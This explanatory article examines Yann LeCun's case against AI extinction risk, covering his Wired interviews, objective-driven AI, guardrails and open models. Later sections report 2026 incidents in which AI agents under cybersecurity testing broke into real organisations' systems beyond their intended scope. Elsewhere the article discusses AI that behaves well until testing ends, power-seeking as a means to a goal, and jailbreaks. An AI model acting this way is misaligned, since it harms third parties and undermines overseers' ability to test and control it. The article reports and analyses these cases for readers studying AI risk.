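# Wired's interviews with Yann LeCun and other sceptics of AI doom

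## Wired's conversations with LeCun, 2023 to 2026

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist and a professor at New York University. He won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the method behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity. LeCun disagrees, and since 2023 he has explained why in two interviews with the technology magazine Wired and in an onstage conference conversation with its editor-at-large, Steven Levy.

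LeCun dismisses extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans by accident, through misuse or by acting against human control. "AI doom" is an informal name for the stronger view that advanced AI is likely to cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Critics call people who hold this view "doomers".

### Three laureates and a one-sentence statement

The three men had worked together long before they disagreed. Hinton began working on neural networks (programs that learn from examples, built from many simple connected units) in 1972, when most of the field thought them nonsense. LeCun sought him out, did a postdoctoral fellowship in his laboratory and then moved to Bell Labs, where he and Bengio were colleagues in the early 1990s. Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* sets out what each contributed. Hinton helped to develop backpropagation, which calculates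 the error at a network's output and sends it back towards the input to improve the network. LeCun developed convolutional networks, which repeat the same feature detectors across an image. Bengio came up with word embeddings, which represent words as patterns of activity in the network.

That 2019 article does not mention extinction. Hinton worried about autonomous weapons, and LeCun about governments tracking people and companies ignoring bias in their algorithms. Bengio thought human-level AI might take "a very long time". LeCun also said that the smartest AI systems had less common sense than a house cat, a comparison he was still making in July 2026 (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, 2026). So the split arose mainly because the other two changed their minds. By the middle of 2023, Hinton had resigned from Google to speak openly about the dangers,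 and Bengio had told an interviewer that he felt "lost" (Taylor, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, 2023).

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories in the *Statement on AI Risk*, followed by the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023) put the total at more than 350. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not sign, and the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta had not signed either.

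The organisers kept the text short so that experts who found such worries hard to voice could sign it. It gives no probability, date or account of how AI would kill anyone. A researcher who thought extinction very unlikely could still have signed, believing that even a small chance of it deserves attention. LeCun's objection goes further. Two weeks later, at a Meta press event in Paris, he called it "just preposterous" that people would accidentally build a superintelligent system that escaped their control (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*). He thought his two friends lacked imagination because they were asking how to make a machine safe before anyone had invented it.

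LeCun also told the reporters in Paris that within a few years the industry would almost completely abandon large language models (LLMs). An LLM is an AI system trained mainly to predict text. It produces an answer word by word, using each word as part of the input for the next. LLMs are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and of most current AI agents. The industry has not abandoned them, and in 2026 LeCun himself complains that Silicon Valley works on little else.

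The public quarrel continued through the autumn. In October LeCun asked in a Facebook post for experts who did not believe in the extinction threat to speak up, and Bengio argued with him there. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* describes the exchange.

### December 2023: "How Not to Be Stupid About AI"

Wired published Levy's interview that December as "How Not to Be Stupid About AI, With Yann LeCun". This account relies on the quotations in TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, so the selection and some of the emphasis are the TechRadar reporter's.

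LeCun complained that, in the public debate, "people are exploiting the fear about the technology", which could scare others away from using it. He also argued that if people are going to read and do most things online through AI assistants, a handful of companies on the American West Coast should not control those assistants. His remedy is open models, such as Meta's then recently released Llama 2, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", though strictly that term also requires more, such as the code and the training data.

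LeCun distinguished between regulating products and regulating research. A company that used AI to make medicines, for example, would still have to obey the strict rules that already govern medicines. But he opposed any attempt "to regulate research and development of AI".

LeCun told Levy that machines would eventually overtake people, and that working with them might be like working with very clever colleagues. But he did not expect them to share human motives, and he saw no reason why intelligence alone would make a machine want to dominate anyone. When engineers give a system a goal, they can build limits into the goal itself, in a design he calls objective-driven AI. He also doubted that artificial general intelligence was near, or even that the phrase meant much, since human intelligence is not one thing.

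Only the claim about AI systems' motives bears directly on extinction. People who exploit fear of AI could be exploiting a fear that is justified. The worry about a few companies holding too much power would stand even if the danger were real, though one would then have to weigh it against the danger of giving powerful models to everybody. The case for leaving research alone relies on the claim about motives. If research could produce a system that resisted its makers, rules that apply only once a product reaches the market would come too late. LeCun is relaxed about research because he does not think a laboratory will produce such a system by accident.

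### March 2026: the bet against language models

By the time of his next Wired interview, LeCun had left Meta for his own start-up. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving after twelve years, and on 10 March 2026 he presented the new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. Investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office had put in $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who used to run a French health-technology company, is chief executive.

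Wired interviewed LeCun about his startup, and eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* (2026) quotes the main points. LeCun called the idea of extending LLMs until they reach human-level intelligence "complete nonsense". He said Meta had had to catch up with the rest of the industry on LLMs, "which is not my interest", so he told Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, that he could do his own work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta".

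That work is on world models, which are learned models that predict how a situation will change, including after an action. With one, a system can predict the results of different actions and pick a sequence that leads to the state it is aiming for. LeCun's case that LLMs cannot do this starts from a difference between text and video, which he explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a senior Google executive. A language has a finite number of words, so a model can assign a probability to every possible next word. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, most of what comes into view was not in the earlier frames, so a system that has to predict it pixel by pixel produces a blur.

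His alternative is called JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture. An encoder turns the input into an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details, and a second part of the network makes predictions within that representation. The hard part is preventing the encoder from giving the same output for every input, which would make prediction trivial without the system learning anything.

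LeCun also objects that a pure LLM does not search for a good plan, although he grants that some newer systems do a version of this by generating many candidate answers and using a second network to choose the best. He adds that developers have to patch LLMs with examples written by experts, which gets ever more expensive because there is always another question the examples did not cover.

If LeCun is right about all of this, today's most prominent systems will not lead to superintelligence, and some of the alarm about them is premature. But the implications for extinction risk are smaller than they may seem, because he is trying to build systems that would lead there. He told Manyika there was "no question" in his mind that machines will one day match humans in every domain, and in Taylor's report from 2023 he had used the same words about machines outsmarting people. At Brown University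 in April 2026 he said that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path towards human-level intelligence, without having reached it, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His technical argument is therefore about method and timing, and if it is sound, superintelligence is still years away. He still needs what he told Levy in 2023 about motives and limits to support the claim that the machines will be harmless when they arrive.

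He does not think current systems are safe, either. At Brown he said that AI agents that can't predict the results of their actions "might be dangerous". French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, which introduces a podcast from that spring, lists among his views that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe. He had told Kahn in 2023 that people who call LLMs unsafe are right, but that LLMs are not the future.

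### June 2026: on stage at VivaTech

The third conversation was a conference session rather than a Wired article. Levy interviewed LeCun for 25 minutes on 17 June 2026 at VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris, under the title "Beyond Language Models: Building AI that Understands the World" (programme in Nachez, 2026, *VivaTech 2026*). The fullest account is French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, named after LeCun's term for people who believe that bigger LLMs will lead to superintelligence. "They took the pill, and now they're hypnotized," he said. He thought the laboratories had convinced themselves of this belief by hiring the same engineers from one another and chasing the same benchmarks.

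He granted that LLMs are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding. He also explained his departure from Meta more fully. In 2025 Zuckerberg had set up a group to connect LeCun's research laboratory with the team behind Llama. The group's short-term aims had drawn the laboratory in, and there was talk of restricting what researchers could publish. When Levy observed that people no longer looked to Meta to carry the torch for open models, LeCun replied, "Carrying the PyTorch", a pun on a free software library for building neural networks.

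LeCun's tone was sharper than in 2023, and this time he named a company. He accused companies like Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". He compared them to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisting the printing press, and said that anyone who blocks this technology because they think it dangerous is "a medieval obscurantist". TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) also reports him making the printing press comparison at VivaTech, but about the United States government, which was then keeping foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models. He may well have meant it to apply to both the companies and the government.

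The comparison depends on his view that LLMs spread knowledge and do not generate it. If he is right, they add little to what a determined person could find in a library. But this view is hard to reconcile with his concession in the same session that they write some kinds of program better than people do. A printing press cannot do that, and whether the skill is dangerous depends on what the programs are for.

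LeCun had not softened his view by the autumn, when he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed that summer's incidents with runaway AI agents on poor design and oversight.

### Whose interest?

Both of LeCun's employers stood to gain from what he was saying. In 2023 Meta was behind its rivals in generative AI, and investors were saying so. The journalist Perrigo noted that Meta could put "unwelcome pressure" on those rivals' businesses by giving its models away. OpenAI and Microsoft were backing a system of licences for very large models, which would have conflicted with Meta's practice of releasing weights, and public fear of AI made such licences more likely. Kahn thought it "probably no coincidence" that LeCun's employer favoured open models. TechRadar's reporter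 found it ironic that a Meta scientist was warning against big West Coast companies.

LeCun's stake in AMI Labs is more personal. The company had no product and no revenue when it raised its billion, according to Capacity's *AI godfather, Yann LeCun who thinks LLMs are a dead-end just raised* (2026), so investors were largely betting that LLMs would stall. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, notes that LeCun is "also selling the alternative". He sells it partly on safety, describing AMI's kind of system on a Singapore Economic Development Board page as "safer and, in a way, more controllable". This gives him a reason to call LLMs unsafe and also a reason to deny that advanced AI as such is a threat, since AMI means to build advanced AI.

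LeCun uses this kind of argument himself. In May 2026 he told Axios, "Don't listen to CEOs," because they have "a vested interest" in making their own products seem powerful (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). This is fair advice, and it also applies to executive chairmen such as LeCun.

But someone with an interest in a claim might make it whether or not it is true, so LeCun's interest is a reason to put less trust in his word alone. It does not weaken an argument that others can check, and it is not evidence for the opposite view. The order of events also counts somewhat in his favour. He was predicting the end of LLMs in June 2023, the same month in which Zuckerberg told staff that generative AI would go into every Meta product, so on that point he was speaking against his employer's plans. AMI Labs, the company built on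 the prediction, came more than two years later. He also kept defending open models after Meta had stepped back from Llama, but this is weaker evidence of his independence, because TechCentral.ie places AMI Labs in the open camp as well.

All this makes it likely that he is sincere. Hinton, who gave up a job at Google to speak out, presumably is too, and they cannot both be right.

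## Why LeCun expects advanced AI to stay under control

LeCun's case rests on three claims that he tends to make together: LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence, intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, and engineers can design an advanced system to stay within limits they set.

LeCun's claim about LLMs bears only on when advanced AI will arrive. If a descendant of ChatGPT outdid people at everything within a few years, he would have to rely on his claims about motives and design. He might have only the claim about motives, because his claim about design concerns the systems he wants to build instead of LLMs. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture, he wrote that LLMs "are not controllable" and that only a major redesign could fix them. So if he has underestimated LLMs, by his own account the world will have very capable machines without dependable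 guardrails.

### Are language models a dead end?

In January 2026 LeCun was still saying that LLMs would never reach humanlike intelligence, while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took the milder view that today's systems are "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026).

The Harvard slides express one of LeCun's reasons as a formula. An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer incorrect, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never.

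The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that errors occur independently and that an answer never recovers from one. People who write long proofs also make mistakes at some rate per line, but they go back and correct them. An LLM can also correct a mistake if it, or a program attached to it, can spot the mistake.

Another of his reasons is that a young child takes in far more data than a large language model is trained on. In 2024 he estimated a large model's training text at about 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at roughly 20 megabytes a second the optic nerves have carried about 10^15 bytes in that time, some fifty times as much. When LeCun presented this calculation to TIME in January 2024, the interviewer objected that the text contains the history of human knowledge, while the child's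 eyes supply only basic facts about space and objects. LeCun replied that most human knowledge is of that basic kind and that nobody writes it down. This is a good explanation of why robots still struggle with housework, but a weaker reason to expect LLMs to fail at work that people do mostly in writing.

Mathematics is work of that kind, and the Harvard slides list "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things LLMs are not good for. In May 2026 LeCun told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", according to Capacity. Six months later the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. (One of the Harvard slides, as it happens, shows off Meta's image generator with a request for a mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot.)

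The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, roughly, the number of primes up to n is very close to what you would get if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error that never grows much beyond the square root of n. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community has verified it. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the right analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A week earlier, forecasters had expected a solution in about 2035.

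The proof refutes the claim that LLMs are no good at mathematics, and it is hard to reconcile with the remark about reasoning. It also counts against what LeCun told TIME in 2024, that LLMs "can't invent new things". He was speaking of the models of the day, but his reason, that they learn from public data, should have applied to their successors too. The proof also shows that the formula leaves out correction. Lean rejects a faulty step, and the model can then try another. If each line were a step with no chance of correction, Claude would have needed an error rate below about one line in 25 million to have an even chance of completing the proof.

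LeCun had more or less replied to this before the event. In his conversation with Manyika he granted that when the outputs are programs or mathematical proofs, "you can run and check them", so a system can rate its own work. One would therefore expect an LLM with a checker attached to do best in mathematics. No program can check a plan for clearing a dinner table in the same way, and the proof is no evidence that LLMs understand the physical world. LeCun could add that a system which generates and tests candidates is no longer a pure LLM, and that a human expert chose the direction.

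This reply makes LeCun's claim less reassuring. If he means only that the bare text predictor, with no search or checking, is a dead end, he may be right, but the leading laboratories already build more than that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction for many years, argues in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including improving AI. That may be too hasty, since much research consists of deciding what is worth testing. But a system could become dangerous by getting very good at testable tasks, even if it never learned to clear a table. After November 2026, it would be unwise to count on LLMs stalling.

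### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun's claim about motives would apply to any advanced AI, including an LLM. He told TIME that the smartest humans do not want to dominate the others, and that many people who are very good at solving problems, himself included, have no desire to be anyone's boss. Where humans do have a drive to dominate, he said, it evolved because we are a social species with hierarchies. Orangutans are clever too, but they live largely alone and have no use for such a drive. An AI system has no such evolutionary history, and no engineer would have a reason to build the drive in.

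The interviewer answered that humans, not orangutans, are the dominant species. A serious argument supports this retort. Orangutans lost most of their forests because people wanted timber and farmland, not because people had an urge to rule over orangutans.

Researchers call the general version of this argument instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's goal is, the system will usually be better able to achieve it if it stays switched on, has more resources and prevents others from changing the goal. It may therefore seek power as a means, without valuing power itself. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, repeats a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a robot whose only goal is to bring coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

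Orangutans and unambitious professors don't refute this argument, because they show only that intelligence can exist without a love of power for its own sake. The argument also doesn't prove that every capable system will grab power. A coffee robot that plans only a few minutes ahead, or that has no means of resisting, gains nothing by trying to resist. The strength of a system's tendency to seek power depends on its goal, how far ahead it plans and what other goals its designers have given it.

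LeCun told TIME that "we set their goals" and that the machines will be "subservient to us". Speaking with Manyika, he compared the relationship to that of a PhD student and an adviser. The student may be smarter, but the adviser still decides what to work on. He noticed the flaw in this comparison himself, since a PhD is meant to make the student autonomous. His claim therefore depends on a method for giving machines goals that keep them subservient, which he believes he has.

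### How objective-driven AI would work

LeCun set out the method in a 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". "Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models", a set of lecture notes from 2023, describes the parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An "actor" proposes sequences of actions, and a world model predicts the states each sequence would lead to. A cost module scores those states, and the system carries out the sequence with the lowest score. One part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, so training cannot alter it. The other part, the "critic", learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost.

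The Harvard slides simplify this by dividing the cost into two kinds. The task cost measures how far the system would end up from its goal. The guardrail cost penalises harm, and it applies to every state along the way, since a plan that ends well may still hurt someone in the middle. If T is the task cost, G the guardrail cost, and a plan leads through predicted states s1, s2 and so on up to sn, the system looks for the plan that minimises

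T(sn) + G(s1) + G(s2) + … + G(sn)

LeCun says this is the same as model predictive control, an established engineering technique. For longer tasks, the system would plan at several levels, with guardrails at each. In his example, getting from his New York office to Paris requires getting to the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires going down to the street.

LeCun wants AI to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers of LLMs train them on examples of good behaviour and hope the behaviour carries over to new situations. An objective-driven system would instead check every plan against its guardrails before acting on it.

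Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicine and chooses the route with the lowest penalty, which rises with travel time. The penalty is 2 for a fast route and 5 for a slow one. The world model predicts that the robot will run into a patient on the fast route, so the guardrail adds 100, bringing that route's penalty to 102. The robot therefore takes the slow route. It doesn't need kindness or an understanding of injury to do this, and a better planner would only find the slow route sooner.

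Now suppose the patient is behind a door, and the world model fails to predict that the door will open. The guardrail penalty for the fast plan is then 0. The fast plan has a cost of 2 and the slow plan a cost of 5, so the robot chooses the fast plan and hits the patient. This happens without anyone tampering with the guardrail, because the guardrail scores predicted states and the prediction was wrong.

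In the slides, the system can handle uncertainty by planning for either the average case or the worst case. The fast route's expected penalty is 2 plus 100 times the probability of a collision, so a robot planning for the average case takes that route whenever it estimates the probability at below 3%. If it estimates 1% and the true figure is 10%, it will still take the fast route. Planning for the worst case would rule out every route in a busy hospital, because a collision is conceivable on all of them. Raising the penalty for a collision doesn't help when the model has missed the danger entirely, because any penalty multiplied by a probability of zero is zero.

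A powerful planner may also make matters worse. When it compares thousands of plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, it will tend to choose plans whose harm the model has overlooked, because the model underestimates their cost. LeCun knows about the problem, and the slides list "Planning with inaccurate world models" among those still to solve. The problem remains open, and Yu (2026) reviews 163 works on the subject in *Towards Safe World Models*, concluding that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors anywhere from observation to feedback can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself.

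### What should the guardrails say?

The robot's guardrail against collisions is easy to write because a collision is a physical event that sensors can detect. Byrnes, who works full time on how to give such systems safe motives, raises the harder case of a guardrail that has to represent something like human welfare.

Byrnes first criticises the drives that LeCun's 2022 paper suggests for the intrinsic cost, including hunger (a low battery, for a robot), pain and curiosity. He argues that each gives the machine a reason to escape human control. For instance, if people might decline to recharge a robot, it will do better by making sure that it can recharge itself. This objection applies less to the Harvard slides, which shift the emphasis to tasks and guardrails, although they still list curiosity as something to add. Byrnes also argues that removing the three drives would not be enough,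 because a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives.

The 2022 paper also proposes social drives, such as finding human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant. It does not explain how to program them, so Byrnes guesses that people would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame for whether a nearby human is in pain, whether a human is happy, and whether a human is praising the robot. Engineers would then train a network on the scores, freeze it and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

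Byrnes thinks this would fail. The frozen network might score people highly if they thanked the machine for heroin, even though it had strapped them to beds and kept them on a permanent drip. Both the network and the critic that predicts its scores would also have to evaluate situations unlike any in their training. Networks often make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and because the machine searches for plans that score well, it would keep finding ones that they score too highly.

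A commenter on the post objected that the cost module would receive the world model's abstract representation of a scene rather than raw video. Byrnes granted that this might ease one of the difficulties. But people would then have to label internal states that they cannot easily read. Those states would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the cost module is supposed never to change, so a guardrail could lose its meaning.

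An obvious fix is to penalise plans that lead the machine into unfamiliar situations. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the simple versions to severely impair the machine's ability to learn and do research, which is the reason for building it.

Good guardrails may still be possible. Byrnes thinks the problem probably has a solution, since humans have drives of roughly this kind and are often kind to each other. But he objects, correctly, that LeCun presents safety as a property of the design when the part that would make it safe does not exist yet. LeCun himself lists "Learning Cost Modules" among the unsolved problems, a few slides before he says that guardrails can make these systems "safe by construction".

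### Safety through repeated engineering

LeCun does not claim to have the guardrails ready. He expects engineers to work them out as they go. He told TIME that it would be "a long, arduous process" of building more and more powerful systems with guardrails, and he ridiculed the idea that someone will switch on a gigantic computer and find a minute later that it has taken over the world. The Harvard slides give his answer to the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want, as "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". (A sandbox is an isolated computing environment from which a program should not be able to reach anything outside.)

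Optimists of this kind usually cite aviation. Engineers built jet airliners without first proving they would be safe, then investigated the crashes and fixed what had gone wrong, and flying is now safer than driving. By the same reasoning, if AI develops gradually, the first badly designed guardrails will be on weak systems, whose failures will be small and will teach engineers what to fix.

Most technologies have become safe through testing and learning from failures, so it is reasonable to hope that AI will too. But this process depends on two conditions that aviation meets. Enough people must survive a failure and remain in charge to learn from it, and a machine that passes its tests must behave the same way afterwards. An aircraft cannot recognise a test flight, but an AI system that plans, and has a goal its makers would want to correct, could have a reason to behave well until the tests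 were over.

LeCun also compares writing guardrails to making laws, which he calls designing objectives for "human and superhuman entities". The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because companies, the most likely example of superhuman entities, employ clever people to find gaps in the law and obey the rest partly because the state is stronger than they are. If an AI system gets past its guardrails, LeCun expects "smarter, good AIs" to take it down, but that works only if people already know how to make smarter AIs good.

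LeCun told TIME that there are "millions of ways" to build AI that would be bad or dangerous, and that what matters is whether there is a way for it to go right. That is the right question for a researcher choosing what to work on, but for everyone else it matters at least as much which way the industry takes. LeCun thinks nearly all of the industry is building AI that can't be controlled.

### The agents that left their tests

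The incidents of summer 2026 were an early test of that process. AI agents being tested at several companies got into real outside systems. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents, though the headline applies the phrase to human extinction. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", inside sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed" by laboratories that do not understand cybersecurity. He attributed the alarm to the influence of effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, and called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded".

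He has a point about the sandboxes, and Anthropic partly agrees with him. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A better sandbox would have prevented all four cases. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

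But the faulty sandbox was only part of the company's explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a statement from the end of August, Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and two "alignment issues" in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Blaming the misconfiguration alone would have been more convenient for Anthropic, since the models were its own products. That counts against the objection LeCun might make, that a company which warns about AI is bound to find such faults.

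A leaky sandbox cannot explain what happened in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, because the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was then their standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It did "exactly" what the testers had asked only if one counts the goal they set and ignores the limits they intended.

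If we read the phrase that way, LeCun has described the failure his critics worry about. Claude got into other people's systems as a means to completing its task, and it need not have wanted to dominate anyone. His explanation is also a problem for his own programme, which relies on sandboxes to let engineers make mistakes safely. If the richest laboratories in the world can't keep today's agents inside one, trial and error is riskier than he suggests.

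The summer's incidents were far from catastrophic, and they involved LLMs with some of their usual safeguards switched off for the tests. LeCun had written in the Harvard slides that LLMs are not controllable, and he can fairly claim that the incidents support that view. His own design has not yet had a comparable test. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that AMI Labs is building world models for industry. Nobody has yet given an objective-driven system Claude's abilities. But it is not obvious that his kind of guardrails would have prevented the four cases in Anthropic's September assessment, because a rule against breaking into real computers adds no penalty when the system's world model represents those computers as simulated.

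## LeCun's case for open models, and the case against

If LeCun is right that advanced AI will pursue whatever goals people give it, it matters a great deal who sets those goals. He fears that a few companies will, and he proposes open models as the remedy. His critics reply that any criminal can also download an open model and give it goals.

### From AI assistants to open models

LeCun gave the argument in full in a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week in June 2026, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. It starts from the fact that people now ask an AI assistant questions they would once have taken to a library. LeCun expects the assistants to move into devices such as the smart glasses he was wearing, where they will hear and eventually see whatever their owners do. Almost everything people read and learn will then pass through the assistants.

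He also said that there is "no such thing as an unbiased AI system". If all assistants come from a few companies in the United States and China, everyone gets those companies' biases, which he considers very dangerous for minority languages, political opinion and democracy. Readers can cope with biased newspapers because there are many of them, and he wants the same variety in assistants. But most countries cannot afford to train a good model from scratch, so they need a base model that anyone can download and adapt.

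LeCun is right about the last step, though it is the easiest to question. A company could keep its weights secret and still let customers adapt the model on its servers, which would produce some variety, but those customers could lose access overnight. In June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic cut off all foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, as Maddyness reported. Nobody can cut off a hospital in Lyon from a model it runs on its own computers.

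He also claims that openness makes AI better and safer. He told TIME in 2024 that opening the technology as widely as possible would speed progress, so that "the bad guys always trail behind". At the UN he recalled that in the late 1990s anyone starting a website had to buy proprietary machines and software from companies such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years cheap hardware running open-source software had replaced those products, and he expects open-source AI to replace proprietary AI in the same way.

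That may be a good forecast of the market, but the security of open-source software depends on strangers finding bugs and users installing the fixes. A criminal who likes what a model does will not install a fix. Criminals can also download published weights on the same day as everyone else, so they fall behind only if other people make better use of the same model.

At the UN, LeCun repeated his comparison with attempts to suppress the printing press. At VivaTech, according to French Tech Journal, he had credited the press with mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, because authorities that suppress information usually say they are protecting the public. But it is a poor guide to how much harm a technology can do, because a press, unlike an LLM, cannot write software for breaking into computers. LeCun also told Levy that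 email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those problems. People could wait to fix them until after they appeared because no single scam was a catastrophe.

### Llama 2, Meta's retreat and Project Tapestry

LeCun told Levy at VivaTech how Meta came to release Llama 2 in July 2023. Its leaders had debated the release every week, and LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued vehemently for it. Finally Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." Many start-ups then built on the model.

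Meta has since changed course. On 8 April 2026 it presented Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept it closed (Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026)). Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Chinese labs had taken the lead in open models, and in July LeCun complained there was "no credible provider of open AI platforms from the West anymore" (French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026)).

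This is awkward for his argument, because a start-up in Nairobi that adapts a Chinese open model still starts with the maker's biases, even if it no longer has to worry that the maker will switch the model off. LeCun recognises the problem. "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process," he says on the web page of AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), his attempt to address it. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched the project with LeCun as its chief science adviser on the day Meta presented its closed model (AI Alliance (2026)).

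In Tapestry, each participant trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the updated weights. The project merges these into an improved base model that everyone receives and may adapt. An Indian archive could contribute to the model without handing over its documents. LeCun hopes that a model built with pooled data and computing power will eventually beat the proprietary systems, because he thinks people will use whichever system is best.

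The AI Alliance published its first results on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained models together without moving any training data. Merging their weights half as often, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had better hardware than the Australian one, finished its data first and took in only a couple of updates from its partner.

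Engineers may well solve those problems. More important for LeCun's argument, extra training on culturally specific material in this early experiment changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. His case for a shared base model relies on people being able to give it their own values, which means changing its behaviour as well as its survey answers. The AI Alliance has made this a task for the next phase. It plans a small base model by the end of 2026, and an attempt at a frontier model no earlier than summer 2027, if it can find the computing power, data and money.

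### What Amodei told the Senate

Dario Amodei put the opposing case to a United States Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, a week after Meta released Llama 2. Amodei (2023) explained in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether LLMs could help someone use biology to cause harm. Causing such harm requires some expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook. The models could supply some of that expertise, "incompletely and unreliably", and he saw a substantial risk that they could supply all of it within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. Even if responsible companies added them, bad actors might steal a model, build their own or repurpose a powerful open one.

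Amodei told the senators that a company hosting a model can moderate its use, change its behaviour and cut off a user, according to a transcript by Tech Policy Press. After an uncontrolled release, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands." He did not object to small and medium-sized open models and called the risks from those released so far "relatively limited", but he worried about where the trend would lead. Bengio, who testified beside him, said he had been a "staunch advocate" of open source throughout his career, but wanted an exception for the tiny minority of software that could be dangerous.

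To see what difference the weights make, suppose a gang wants to break into a hospital's network and hold its records to ransom.

If a company hosts the model, the gang has to open an account and ask for help. If the model refuses, the gang can reword the request until it finds a "jailbreak", a wording that gets past the safeguards. The testing group Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But every request passes through the company's servers, where monitoring software may flag it even if the jailbreak works. The company can then close the account, repair the safeguard for all users and, in an emergency, withdraw the model.

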